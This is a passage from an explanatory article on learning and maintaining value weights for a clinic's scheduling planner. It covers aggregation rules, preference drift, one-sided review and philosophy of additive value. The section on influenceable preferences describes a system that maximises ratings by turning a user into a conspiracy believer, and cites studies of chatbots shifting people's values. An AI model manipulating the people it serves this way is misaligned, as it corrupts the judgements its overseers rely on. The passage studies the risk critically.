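The result is worse for the minority if people exaggerate. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average exactly what the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute at any equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports that neither group could gain by changing its own. For a 30% minority, no equilibrium exists if the angle between the two groups' preferred weights is about 155° or more.

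In this model, people report their weights directly. Overseers who only judge cases would find it harder to exaggerate so precisely, but they could still choose the shorter wait every time, however many fewer patients the clinic sees. The model also assumes that choices are spread evenly in all directions, which is rarely true of real plans. The exact percentages therefore won't apply in a clinic, but the cancelling effect probably will.

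Other rules also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight gives a person acting alone no reason to lie, but if people fall into two groups, each with the same preferences throughout, the majority always wins. Picking one person's weights at random gives the minority its proportional share of decisions and also rewards honesty. Feffer and colleagues report the objection that this method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't picked. They recommend pairing any voting rule with discussion, so that people hear each other's reasons before the rule combines their preferences.

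People also answer the same case inconsistently. In the closest pair that Boerstler and colleagues tested, 52.9% of answers favoured patient A, while individuals departed from their own usual choice about 14% of the time. A majority that small could easily disappear if the same people answered again.

Every method of this kind also faces a moral objection. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that preferences are facts about people, and that combining them doesn't show what is right. If a culture values members of an ethnic minority less, an accurate average of its preferences will give them less weight too. A fairer voting rule would not help if the minority had few votes or if most voters shared the prejudice. The clinic might therefore decide in advance to exclude some features, such as a patient's ethnicity, from the score, regardless of the overseers'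 choices.

### Separate weights for separate groups

Averaging across people produces a single set of weights, which hides disagreement. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead look for groups of people with similar priorities and learn weights for each group.

The method assumes that people largely agree on what a value means but differ on how much it matters. Two people might agree that one car journey is safer than another and still disagree on whether the extra safety is worth the delay. The program therefore asks two kinds of question: which option is better for a particular value, such as safety, and which is better overall. It then works roughly like this:

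1. It uses an initial set of answers to estimate a shared score for each value and a set of weights for each group.
2. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall choices.
3. It adjusts the shared scores and the groups' weights to fit the answers better.
4. It learns how to act on each group's weights, asks people about the resulting behaviour and returns to step 2.

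More groups can represent people more accurately, but the result is less useful if two groups make nearly the same choices. The program balances these aims by minimising

(1 − accuracy) / (1 + smallest difference between groups).

Accuracy is the share of a person's overall choices that their group's weights reproduce, averaged across people. The difference between two groups is the share of choices for which their weights predict different answers.

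Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in two small worlds. In the first, firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives by any means. The method usually found four groups where there were five true sets of weights, and these groups reproduced 96.8% of individual preferences, compared with 92.2% for an existing method. In the second, a car balanced reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The method represented 14 true sets of weights with four to six groups, with 90.8% accuracy compared with 89.0% for the existing method. It sometimes found two groups whose weights differed but led to the same behaviour.

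These simulated people had fixed weights and a shared understanding of each value, so the tests provide little evidence about people who change their answers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which introduced an earlier version for single decisions, acknowledges that a shared understanding may not exist in multicultural societies. For instance, a clinic's overseers might disagree on whether fairness between villages means equal waits or equal numbers of visits.

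Separate weights are most useful when each group can have its own plan, as with navigation software that offers some drivers a fast route and others a comfortable one. The clinic has only one nurse to send, so it needs a single plan. It could still use each group's weights to find the plans the groups disagree on most, and discuss those instead of averaging out the disagreement.

It would also have to find out what the groups represent. In the 2025 study, the groups that the method found in real travel choices partly reflected why people were travelling, such as for shopping or business. Likewise, overseers who seem to value short waits more than their colleagues do may just be reviewing plans for sicker patients.

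## What happens to learned weights over time?

Weights that suit the clinic this year may not next year. The planner may start choosing different plans, or people may object to plans they used to accept. Either can be a sign of drift, a change over time in the weights, or in the values or conditions they should reflect.

### Four sources of drift

Suppose the clinic has settled on a ratio of 0.3 and the planner chooses plan B. A year later, the overseer starts to object.

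People's values may have changed. After a patient dies waiting for the nurse, for instance, the overseer may come to care more about long waits. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) lists new information, social influence and cultural trends among the reasons preferences shift. If values have changed, the clinic needs new weights.

Conditions may instead have changed while the overseer's values stayed the same. During a flu outbreak, the patients the nurse leaves out are sicker than usual, so giving up four visits to shorten a wait does more harm, and the overseer rejects plans based on the old ratio. A higher weight on patients would help during the outbreak but be too high afterwards, whereas a feature for how ill patients are would work in both periods.

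The clinic may also have a new overseer. If the previous one had a ratio of 0.3 and the new one has a ratio of 0.1, the judgements will change even though neither person has changed their mind. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a system with several users should store what it has learned about each one and switch when the user changes. That would suit a personal assistant, but the clinic serves the same villages whoever is on duty, so its managers have to decide whether a change of staff should change the weights.

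Finally, the update process itself may have moved the weights. The program learns from mistaken corrections as well as sound ones, and the errors can add up even if the overseer, their values and the conditions all stay the same. The clinic should undo this kind of change.

### How much should old judgements count?

A program that keeps learning has to decide how much influence to give old judgements. Suppose the overseer's answers each month provide a rough estimate of their ratio, and the program updates its own estimate like this:

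new estimate = old estimate + step × (this month's answer − old estimate).

If the step shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of months so far, the estimate is the plain average of all the answers. If the step is fixed, an answer loses influence as it ages. With a step of 0.1, its influence falls by 10% every month.

Say the overseer's ratio is 0.1 for 40 months and then rises to 0.3. The planner switches from plan A to plan B when its estimate of that ratio passes 0.2.

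| Step | Estimate 10 months after the change | Months until the planner switches | Influence of the latest answer after 50 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, 1/n | 0.14 | 41 | 2% |
| Fixed, 0.1 | 0.23 | 7 | 10% |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 0.30 | 2 | 40% |

With the shrinking step, the planner makes the wrong choice for more than three years. The step of 0.4 catches up in two months, but it also responds to noise. If an overseer with a steady ratio of 0.1 gives an answer of 0.4 on a bad day, the estimate jumps to 0.22 and the planner wrongly switches to B.

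Son and colleagues use the same idea to train language models on people's choices between two responses. They fit the logistic model but multiply each judgement's importance by a factor γ for every time step of its age. If γ is 0.95, a judgement 14 steps older than the newest counts about half as much. They divide the resulting error into a learning part, which comes from limited and noisy data, and a tracking part, which comes from changes in preferences since people gave their answers. Their analysis sets

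γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)),

where B is an upper limit on how far the right weights move in total, d is the number of weights and T is the number of time steps. With two weights, 100 steps and a B of 0.5, γ is 0.95. If B is 8, γ falls to 0.8. This is helpful only if the designer knows roughly how much people's preferences will change, which a clinic rarely would.

Son and colleagues tested the method on artificial records in which opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. A language model trained by discounting older judgements identified the preferred response at the final step more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored the age of judgements. When preferences changed suddenly near the end of a record, the gap reached 20%. Adding the date to each question hardly helped. Discounting did no harm when preferences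 stayed the same.

In these tests, the newest preferences were correct by design, which favours discounting older judgements. A clinic that can't tell a real change of mind from noise could compromise by shrinking the step size over time and resetting it when there is independent evidence of a change, such as a run of rejections in random audits.

### Drift from one-sided review

No step size can make up for judgements that all push the weights the same way. Suppose the weights are (0.96, 0.30), as they were after the first correction. Very long waits have become rare, and the clinic has lowered its alarm from 24 hours to 8. Plan B has a 10-hour wait, which sets off the alarm, while Plan C has a 2-hour wait and never does. The overseer's own ratio is 0.3, so they prefer B to C.

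The overseer usually approves B, and the program then leaves the weights unchanged. Occasionally, the overseer looks only at the wait and says C would have been better. Replacing B with C changes the features by (−6, +8), so a step of 0.01 adds (−0.06, +0.08) to the weights.

| Mistakes so far | Weights | Ratio | B's lead over C | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.96, 0.30) | 0.31 | 3.36 | B |
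| 1 | (0.90, 0.38) | 0.42 | 2.36 | B |
| 2 | (0.84, 0.46) | 0.55 | 1.36 | B |
| 3 | (0.78, 0.54) | 0.69 | 0.36 | B |
| 4 | (0.72, 0.62) | 0.86 | −0.64 | C |

After the fourth mistake, the ratio passes 0.75 and the planner switches to C, which leaves out six more patients. If w1 and β are both 1 for this overseer, the chance of each mistake under the logistic model is 2.7%, so four mistakes would take about 150 reviews. An overseer who is right 97% of the time can therefore end up with a planner that gets this choice wrong every time. Because C never sets off the alarm, nobody reviews it and the weights stop changing.

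Shrinking the steps only delays the problem. If they shrink as 0.01/√n, the planner switches after the sixth mistake.

Auditing some plans that raise no alarm helps more. The overseer will eventually compare C with B and choose B, which returns the weights to (0.78, 0.54) and makes the planner choose B again. But B's lead is then only 0.36, so the next mistake will reverse the decision again. The perceptron updates the weights only when the overseer disagrees with the planner, whereas logistic fitting would also update them each time the overseer confirmed B over C, and so would keep moving them back.

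*Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) describes a similar loop in a simulated tutoring system. When the system misclassified a student's language difficulty as a failure to understand the subject, it made the material easier, and its estimate of the student stayed too low. The paper argues that reducing the average error is not enough, and that the system must guarantee students a regular return to material at the right level. The clinic's equivalent would be a guaranteed supply of reviews in which the overseer can say that too many visits were lost for the sake of a short wait.

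Overseers may also become less critical, so fewer objections may not mean that the weights have improved. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) suggests, based on a theoretical framework rather than measurements, that people who use a language model for a long time may correct it less, check it less and tolerate more errors.

### Preferences that depend on what came before

An overseer can also seem to change their mind when they are responding consistently to what has already happened. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, study such preferences and cite Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, where a storm left staff unable to evacuate every patient. Over several days, the staff moved from putting the most vulnerable first to trying to do the most good overall.

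Their model gives each group a weight and a cap:

value = w1 × min(x1, c1) + … + wn × min(xn, cn).

Here xi is the share of group i that has received help, and ci is the cap, the share at which further help to that group stops adding value. A group with a large weight has priority until it reaches its cap, and then other groups move ahead of it. Fixed weights without caps can't represent this, because the order of the groups would never change.

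Chen and colleagues asked 33 online workers to imagine an epidemic with one effective cure and too few doses. Each person answered 20 questions, chosen to help estimate both their weights and their caps. Every question compared two plans for the next three rounds of doses and showed how many people in each group would be cured, die or remain at risk. A plan could favour the elderly, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who had followed public-health advice, military personnel or essential workers.

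On average, caregivers had the highest priority when few people had received the cure. As coverage rose, the elderly and people who had followed health advice gained priority. Military personnel started slightly ahead of the medically vulnerable and essential workers but ended up last.

The sample was too small to establish statistical significance. The model also assumes part of the result, because further doses to a group with a positive weight can only become less valuable as the group's coverage rises. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, and Chen and colleagues found that they generally matched the estimated preferences.

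The clinic's overseer might have a similar rule. Suppose the first 10 visits to a remote village each month are worth 2 points each, and any further visits that month are worth nothing. A visit to the nearby town is always worth 1 point. Each week the nurse can make five visits to the village or six to the town.

| Week | Village visits so far | Value of five village visits | Value of six town visits | Overseer's choice |
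|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Village |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 6 | Village |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 6 | Town |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 | Town |

A program with one fixed weight for each place can't fit all four choices. In weeks 1 and 2, a village visit must be worth more than 1.2 town visits, and in weeks 3 and 4 it must be worth less. The program would model the overseer as inconsistent or as having changed their mind halfway through the month. Discounting old answers makes this worse, because the learned weights favour the town by the end of the month, when the count starts again and the overseer wants the village first.

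The overseer's rule never changed, so the remedy is to add a feature that counts village visits up to the limit of 10. To check for a rule like this, the clinic could show the overseer a first-week case in the fourth week. If they choose the village again, the visit history explains their answers. The Dow scheduler also had a stable reason for priorities that shifted during a schedule.

### When the planner influences its overseers

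The planner's decisions may change what people want. Suppose the planner chooses C for a year, the overseer gets used to two-hour waits, and their ratio rises from 0.3 to 1. The overseer now sincerely prefers C to B, but might not have if the planner had kept choosing B.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models systems whose actions can change both the world and the standards by which a person judges it. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. Bob doesn't want this and values the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings over three or more steps, it gets the highest total by converting him.

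Following Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but the same rule fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man called Derek has the ambition, above all others, to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose preferences should count, and find an objection to each.

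| Preferences that count | Objection |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system can gain by making people easier to please |
| Those they have at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so the system has a free hand to change people |
| Those they had at the start | The system may hold people to values they would have outgrown, or make them unhappy, like Derek |
| Those they would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on these values, and may still influence them |
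| Those of each moment, if the system leaves the development of preferences unchanged | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Those of each moment, with the system looking only one step ahead | The system plans less well and can still influence people, for example with clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to make that moral judgement, and the system may still lead people away from it |
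| All of them, with no version of the person worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

Asking people again at intervals doesn't solve the problem. Once Bob is a believer, he will say he wants more of the same, and the clinic's overseer would confirm the ratio of 1 at every annual review.

These deliberately simple examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. The clinic's planner also has no incentive to change anyone's views, because it scores one week's plans and ignores their effect on the overseer, though it can still influence the overseer by accident.

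The evidence on how long such influence lasts is mixed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports that shifts in moral ratings were still present after two weeks and had grown, though the growth was not statistically significant. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports only a temporary shift towards more personal priorities after people interacted with language models.

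Influence may also build up across generations of a system. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models learn from people whom earlier models have already influenced, and so entrench existing beliefs. It found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. These drops fit the hypothesis, but other changes at the time of a release could have contributed.

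### Limiting influence or keeping up with change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence is unavoidable and often harmless. They object that a rule requiring every version of a person to be at least as well off would often recommend doing nothing. They would instead let a system influence people's preferences, but limit both the shift at any one time and the total shift. The system would measure the shift against how preferences would have developed under a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.

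They add four other conditions. The system should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and people should still endorse the outcome at the end. The system should not increase factual errors that affect what people want. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

This is more practical than forbidding all influence, but Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the limits should be or which baseline to use. Those are the difficult questions for the clinic. An overseer would have got used to 30-hour waits after a year with plan A, or 10-hour waits after a year with plan B, and neither is an obviously neutral baseline.

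Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, are more concerned that AI assistants will hold people to their old values. In their model, an assistant keeps an estimate of a person's values. At each step, the estimate moves towards the person's values by a fraction λ of the gap. The person's values move towards the estimate by a fraction α, and towards values that suit current conditions by a fraction w. The model also includes social influence and random change. Without those two, if conditions change at a steady speed v, the equations imply that the person's values trail behind by

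(v / w) × (1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, α is 0 and the lag is v/w. If α is 0.2, an assistant that learns slowly (λ = 0.1) triples the lag, while one that learns faster (λ = 0.5) increases it by only 40%. Frequent updating therefore helps people adapt, but it also makes the system more sensitive to noise.

The simulated people use the assistant more when its estimate matches their values. A person and an assistant can therefore keep agreeing while both fall behind changing conditions. A clinic could likewise fail to notice that its weights are out of date if it judged them only by how rarely the overseer objects. But the model assumes that some values suit current conditions best, and people in a moral dispute may disagree about which values do.

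Tomašev and colleagues also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to combine a person's past, present and expected future values in a weighted sum. This avoids picking the values of a single moment, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

Another approach is to ask how a preference changed instead of when. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, counts a change as genuine moral learning if the person reflects on the model's view, adopts it thoughtfully and feels that it represents their own values. It also accepts changes that follow from correcting a factual mistake. For a clinic, these criteria seem more useful than a rule that always favours earlier or later preferences. But people can feel that a view is their own without noticing that a chatbot persuaded them of it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences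 as basic at all.

### Safeguards against drift

While these questions remain open, the clinic can make changes in its weights visible and reversible. It should keep every version, with the date, the judgements behind it and the names of the people who gave them. If it discovers that four mistaken reviews raised the ratio to 0.86, it can return to the weights (0.96, 0.30) and relearn from there without those reviews. It also needs to keep the old features and travel times, because the same weights can produce different plans when these change.

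After each update, the planner can replay a set of old cases on which the overseer has given a considered verdict. The clinic should check the margins as well as the choices. In the one-sided example, replaying B against C would have shown B's lead shrinking from 3.36 to 0.36 before the decision changed. Asking overseers about some of the same cases again helps identify the source of the drift.

| What the clinic finds | Likely source |
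|---|---|
| The planner's choice in an old case has changed, but the overseer's has not | The update process |
| The same overseer now gives a different answer | A change in values, perhaps through the planner's influence |
| A new overseer disagrees with the previous one's verdict | The change of staff |
| The overseer confirms the old verdicts but rejects new plans | Changed conditions |

The clinic should repeat close cases, since people often reverse their judgements on those by chance. It could also ask an overseer at another clinic, who has never worked with the planner, to judge the same cases. If that person gives the old answers, the planner's influence becomes a more likely explanation for the change. If the clinic's own overseers have changed their minds for good reasons, the clinic should retire the old verdicts instead of forcing the weights to match them.

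Scheduled reviews can catch drift that sets off no alarm. For example, the lung committee found its faulty blood-type points this way, in its three-month check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also gives a theoretical reason to revise a score regularly.

The clinic can also limit the size of changes, but a limit on each update is not enough. None of the four mistakes raised the ratio by more than 0.17, so a limit of 0.2 per update would have allowed all of them. A limit of 0.2 on the total change since the last review would have blocked the second mistake. Kanwal and Tran also combine limits on single and total shifts, though theirs apply to people's preferences.

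Such limits also slow down changes that the clinic wants. Harland and colleagues note that small adjustments may seem steadier to users but take longer to add up to a large change. If the overseer's ratio really rose from 0.3 to 1, the adjustment would take four quarters under a limit of 0.2 per quarter. That may be acceptable for a gradual change in values, but not in an epidemic. The clinic therefore needs a way to override the limit, with a named person responsible for approving the change.

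## Does a judgement on one case carry over to others?

When the clinic raises its trade-off ratio because an overseer preferred plan B to plan A, it applies the new ratio to every plan it considers from then on, even though the overseer compared only two. Whether the overseer would accept the resulting decisions about other plans depends on an assumption about how people value plans, and nobody asked the overseer about that assumption.

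### The same difference in a different place

A weighted sum ranks two plans using only the differences between them. B sees four fewer patients than A and shortens the longest wait by 20 hours, so the sum must rank any other pair with those differences the same way. If a new road cut eight hours from both waits, for example, the ranking would not change.

| Choice | More patients | Shorter wait |
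|---|---|---|
| Before the road | A: 100 patients, 30 hours | B: 96 patients, 10 hours |
| After the road | E: 100 patients, 22 hours | F: 96 patients, 2 hours |

B beats A if the ratio is above 0.2, and F beats E under the same condition, so a program that learns weights will treat a preference for B as a preference for F. But an overseer could reasonably want B in the first case and E in the second. They may think a 30-hour wait is dangerous and a 22-hour wait merely bad, and see little benefit in cutting a 10-hour wait to two.

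A curved penalty can represent this. If the score subtracts 0.006 times the square of the wait, A scores 94.6 and B 95.4, while E scores 97.1 and F 96.0. The planner now picks B over A and E over F, as the overseer wants. The score is still additive but no longer linear.

A weighted sum of raw hours assumes that each hour of waiting counts the same, whether it is the third or the thirtieth. Replacing raw hours with a nonlinear function of waiting time can fix this. The sum also assumes that a given wait counts the same whatever else is true of the plan, which no function of waiting time alone can fix.

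### Preferential independence

Suppose the villages have a telephone line to a doctor. When it works, a long wait is unpleasant but rarely dangerous, so the overseer prefers A to B, but they prefer B to A when the line is down.

Adding a feature for whether the line is working doesn't help, however large its weight. A and B are plans for the same day, so the feature adds the same amount to both scores and cannot change which is higher.

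The condition that the overseer's preferences break is preferential independence. Divide the features into two groups, and write a plan as (s, r), where s lists its values on the first group and r its values on the second. The first group is preferentially independent of the second if

(s, r) is better than (s′, r) for one r ⇒ (s, r) is better than (s′, r) for every r.

In words, when two plans share some features, the level of those shared features must not affect which plan is better. An additive score has the form

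V = v1(x1) + v2(x2) + … + vn(xn),

where each feature x has its own function v, straight or curved. The terms for shared features cancel when the planner compares two plans, so an additive score can fit people's preferences only if every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest.

Schwarz, who defends additive value in *Is value additive?*, calls this condition separability. The reverse also holds under some technical assumptions, so preferences that satisfy separability can always be represented by a sum. If there are only two features, a further condition is needed. One of the assumptions is that adjusting one feature can make up for a change in another. A consideration with absolute priority over all others would violate this.

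The condition is about how people rank plans, not how the scores are calculated, so a score that multiplies objectives can still meet it. For example, if the clinic multiplied patients by (40 − hours), A would score 1,000 and B 2,880. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the order of the plans, as long as both factors are positive.

Real preferences sometimes break the condition. Some participants in the national kidney exercise wanted a patient's distance from the donor hospital to count more when the kidney was lower quality. Kidney quality is the same for all the patients competing for that kidney, just as the telephone line is the same for A and B. If quality affects who should come first, no additive score over those features can represent these preferences.

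### Ross: reasons without a fixed exchange rate

Moral philosophers have argued about the same assumption in different terms. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) rejected two simple theories of duty. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises, never give way to duties such as relieving distress. G. E. Moore's theory was that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible.

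Ross proposed instead that several kinds of consideration bear on what we ought to do, including promises, past wrongs that call for repair, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. Each gives rise to a prima facie duty, which would be one's actual duty if no other morally significant consideration applied. When these duties conflict, a person has to study the situation and form an opinion about which is more pressing.

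One of Ross's examples closely resembles a question about trade-off ratios. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross thinks we should keep the promise, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking it. But he thinks we should break a trivial appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident.

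On Ross's view, a designer could not turn this into a weight, such as a bonus of 200 units for each promise, because how binding a duty is depends on the circumstances. Ross also holds that no principle takes us from the separate considerations to the overall verdict. He compares reaching that verdict to judging a poem's beauty, which nobody does by adding up the poem's good and bad qualities.

According to Ross, whether a consideration counts for or against an action carries over from one case to another. Breaking a promise always tends to be wrong, even when it is right overall. We learn this from particular cases and then see that it holds generally. The clinic could learn from one case that long waits count against a plan and apply this everywhere, but it could not assume that five hours of waiting always count as much as one patient.

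Ross also points out that a duty remains even when something outweighs it, so someone who rightly breaks a promise should still make it up to the person they let down. In the clinic's score, by contrast, the four patients left out have no further effect once B beats A, unless the designer adds a feature that gives them priority the following week.

### Kagan's objection to contrasting cases

A common way to test whether a factor matters is to compare two cases that differ only in that factor. The philosopher James Rachels imagined two men, Smith and Jones. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones intends to drown his own cousin but finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

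Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this kind of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) sets out the argument:

1. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor.
2. This follows only if an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor.
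3. But somebody else can describe a pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die, although nothing else differs.
4. If both pairs are good evidence, killing both is and isn't worse than letting die. So the inference from a single pair must be invalid.

Kagan also asked why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined by some other function. This second objection is less serious for a planner, since a product of positive factors can be rewritten as a sum. The first objection directly affects what overseers should be asked.

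Suppose the clinic's designer shows the overseer two plans that differ only in the longest wait. The telephone line is working, and the overseer doesn't mind which plan the clinic uses. If the designer concludes that waiting has no weight, the planner will also ignore long waits when the line is down.

The kidney exercise relied on contrasts of this kind, between otherwise identical patients. But an answer given when their other features have one set of values doesn't show what the answer would be if those shared values were different.

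Another pair of cases in the encyclopedia comes from Philippa Foot. In the first, someone frames and kills an innocent man to save five people from a riot. In the second, someone turns a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Most readers thought the first was wrong and the second permissible, but a score that counted only deaths would treat them alike.

### Dancy: reasons that change direction

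Ross thought that the strength of a consideration can vary from case to case, but its direction can't. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks the direction can vary too. On this view, known as holism about reasons, a fact that counts in favour of an act in one context may count for nothing in another, or count against it.

The number of patients seen, the clinic's most basic feature, normally counts in favour of a plan. It could count against the plan if the nurse has caught an infection that is dangerous to frail people, because each extra visit exposes somebody else. A program that learned its weights in normal weeks would still send the nurse to as many homes as possible.

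Dancy concludes from holism that moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of general principles. If that is right, no list of weights could replace judgement in new cases. But a few examples of reversal aren't enough to support his conclusion, because a feature that changes direction once a year can still have a useful weight the rest of the time, provided somebody notices when the exception arises. The practical disagreement is about whether people can list the exceptions in advance.

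### Finer features

One reply to all these examples is that they use the wrong features. Schwarz enjoys cycling and listening to music, but not both at once, because doing both makes it impossible to concentrate on either. Value is not additive over cycling and music alone, but it is once the ability to concentrate, which Schwarz also cares about, is included as a feature.

The same reply works for the clinic. The overseer may care about hours without access to medical care rather than hours of waiting. When the telephone line works, that number is zero for both plans, so A is better because more patients are seen. The judgement about the infected nurse also makes sense if the overseer cares about how many patients benefit from a visit.

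A designer who can't find such a feature can use an interaction term, a new feature made by multiplying two existing ones. Let "line down" be 1 when the telephone line is down and 0 otherwise:

score = patients − 0.1 × hours − 0.2 × (hours × line down).

When the line is working, the ratio is 0.1 and A scores 97 to B's 95, but when it is down, the ratio is 0.3 and B scores 93 to A's 91. The score is still a weighted sum, so the usual learning methods can find all the weights.

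The number of possible interactions is a problem, since eight features form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. Determining the weight of each new term requires judgements on cases where that combination occurs. Schwarz accepts that, if all else fails, one could treat each complete description of the world as a single feature with its own value. That would fit any preferences, but a judgement on one case would then have no bearing on any other.

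*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives an example, inspired by Kant, in which the value of happiness depends on whether the person is virtuous. It is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. This would be impossible if happiness and virtue each had a fixed value, because happiness would then make the same difference to everyone.

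Brown replies that virtue and happiness are the wrong parts to add, because they overlap. "This person is virtuous" and "this person is happy" both imply "this person is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts the shared part twice. The smallest parts that don't overlap are statements that each rule out one complete case. Suppose the four cases have the values in the second column.

| Case | Value of the case | Value of "this is not the case" |
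|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 5 | −3 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 1 | 1 |
| Vicious and happy | −2 | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 |

For someone virtuous and happy, the last three statements in the right-hand column are true, and their values add up to 5. The same calculation gives the correct value in the other cases. So Kant's view is compatible with additive value.

However, fitting the four cases took four numbers. Different values for the cases would have produced different values for the parts, and knowing three of the cases would not have helped to predict the fourth. Brown concludes that additivity, properly defined, hardly constrains the value of whole cases.

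This answers the philosophical question well but doesn't help a designer much. Brown can choose the parts after deciding what the wholes are worth, whereas a planner needs a short list of measurable features before the next case arrives. Once that list is fixed, the additive assumption is a real restriction.

### Default weights with exceptions

A compromise between fixed weights and Dancy's position is that every reason has a default weight, which it keeps unless some identifiable circumstance changes it. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) adopt this view, which they credit to the philosopher Chris Tucker, and turn it into a program. A circumstance that changes a weight can be an amplifier, which increases it, an attenuator, which reduces it, or an undercutter, which cancels it.

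In their example, you promised your mother that you would eat a piece of cake, but your niece is hungry and would enjoy it as much as you would. She also stole a toy earlier that day, which is a reason not to reward her. Then you learn that she sincerely regrets the theft, and your mother releases you from the promise.

| | Eat the cake | Give it to your niece |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights | Promise 2 + your pleasure 2 = 4 | Hunger 3 + her pleasure 2 − theft 3 = 2 |
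| With both further facts | Promise 0 + your pleasure 2 = 2 | Hunger 3 + her pleasure 2 − theft 1 = 4 |

The regret and the release reverse the decision, although neither is itself a reason to do anything with the cake. The release stops the promise from counting as a reason, and the regret makes the theft count for less.

For the clinic, waiting could have a default weight of 0.3 per hour, with a working telephone line as an attenuator that reduces it to 0.1. The arithmetic is the same as with the interaction term, but the scheme adds a policy for unfamiliar cases, which is to apply the learned weight unless a known exception is present. This seems close to how people use experience, and it gives the overseer something definite to object to.

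It doesn't remove the assumption, though, because the program now applies each exception the same way in every case. A working telephone line, for example, always reduces the weight by the same amount. None of the three modifiers can reverse a reason either, so the designer would have to think of the risk of infection beforehand and enter it as a separate reason against each visit.

### Learning the weights of reasons

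Alcaraz and colleagues tested whether a program could recover such weights from cases with known answers. They generated a random network of reasons and modifiers, gave each a weight and used the network to work out the right action in 500 cases with five options each. They gave the program 200 of these cases with their answers and held out the other 300.

The program searched for weights with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

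1. It starts with ten candidate sets of weights.
2. It scores each set by how many training cases it gets right.
3. It keeps the best sets and replaces others with mixtures of two parents.
4. It changes a weight at random here and there, and repeats the process for 100 generations.

With 50 reasons and modifiers, the learned weights gave the right answer in 90% to 95% of the held-out cases, depending on how the modifiers combined with the reasons. With 100 reasons and modifiers, accuracy stayed above 80%. Even when each training answer had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one, the learned weights were right at least 90% of the time.

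Much of this success came from the network's structure rather than its weights. The structure specified which facts were reasons for or against which options, and which facts modified which reasons. With every weight set to 2.5, the program got 62% to 73% of cases right before any learning. Learning therefore added about 22 to 28 percentage points, less than the 30 to 40 that Alcaraz and colleagues report.

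The experiment shows that default weights can carry over to new cases when the world works as the model assumes. It can't show whether moral judgements work that way, because the same network produced both the training cases and the held-out ones. It also tested only random errors in the training data, not consistent ones such as an overseer always overlooking the number of patients. More reassuringly, accuracy stayed between 92% and 96% when the program used a different rule for combining modifiers from the one that had generated the data, so a designer may not need to get that rule exactly right.

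### Learning principles from ethicists' verdicts

GenEth, a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, learns explicit principles instead of weights. According to Alcaraz and colleagues, its philosophical basis is Ross's theory. Experts first name the ethically relevant features in some area, such as preventing harm to a patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. They then say which action is right in a set of dilemmas.

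GenEth describes each action by a few whole numbers, usually from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for strong support. Suppose action 1 mostly prevents harm but shows some disrespect for the patient's autonomy, so it scores (1, −1). Action 2 strongly respects autonomy but allows moderate harm, so it scores (−1, 2). If the experts choose action 2, the system looks for a general principle that agrees with this verdict and all the others. It uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples.

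A principle might be that an action is right if it is at least three levels better on autonomy and at most two levels worse on harm. Unlike a trade-off ratio, this principle doesn't settle a case with a gain of six levels and a loss of four, so it commits the designer to less. A doctor can also read the principle and disagree with it.

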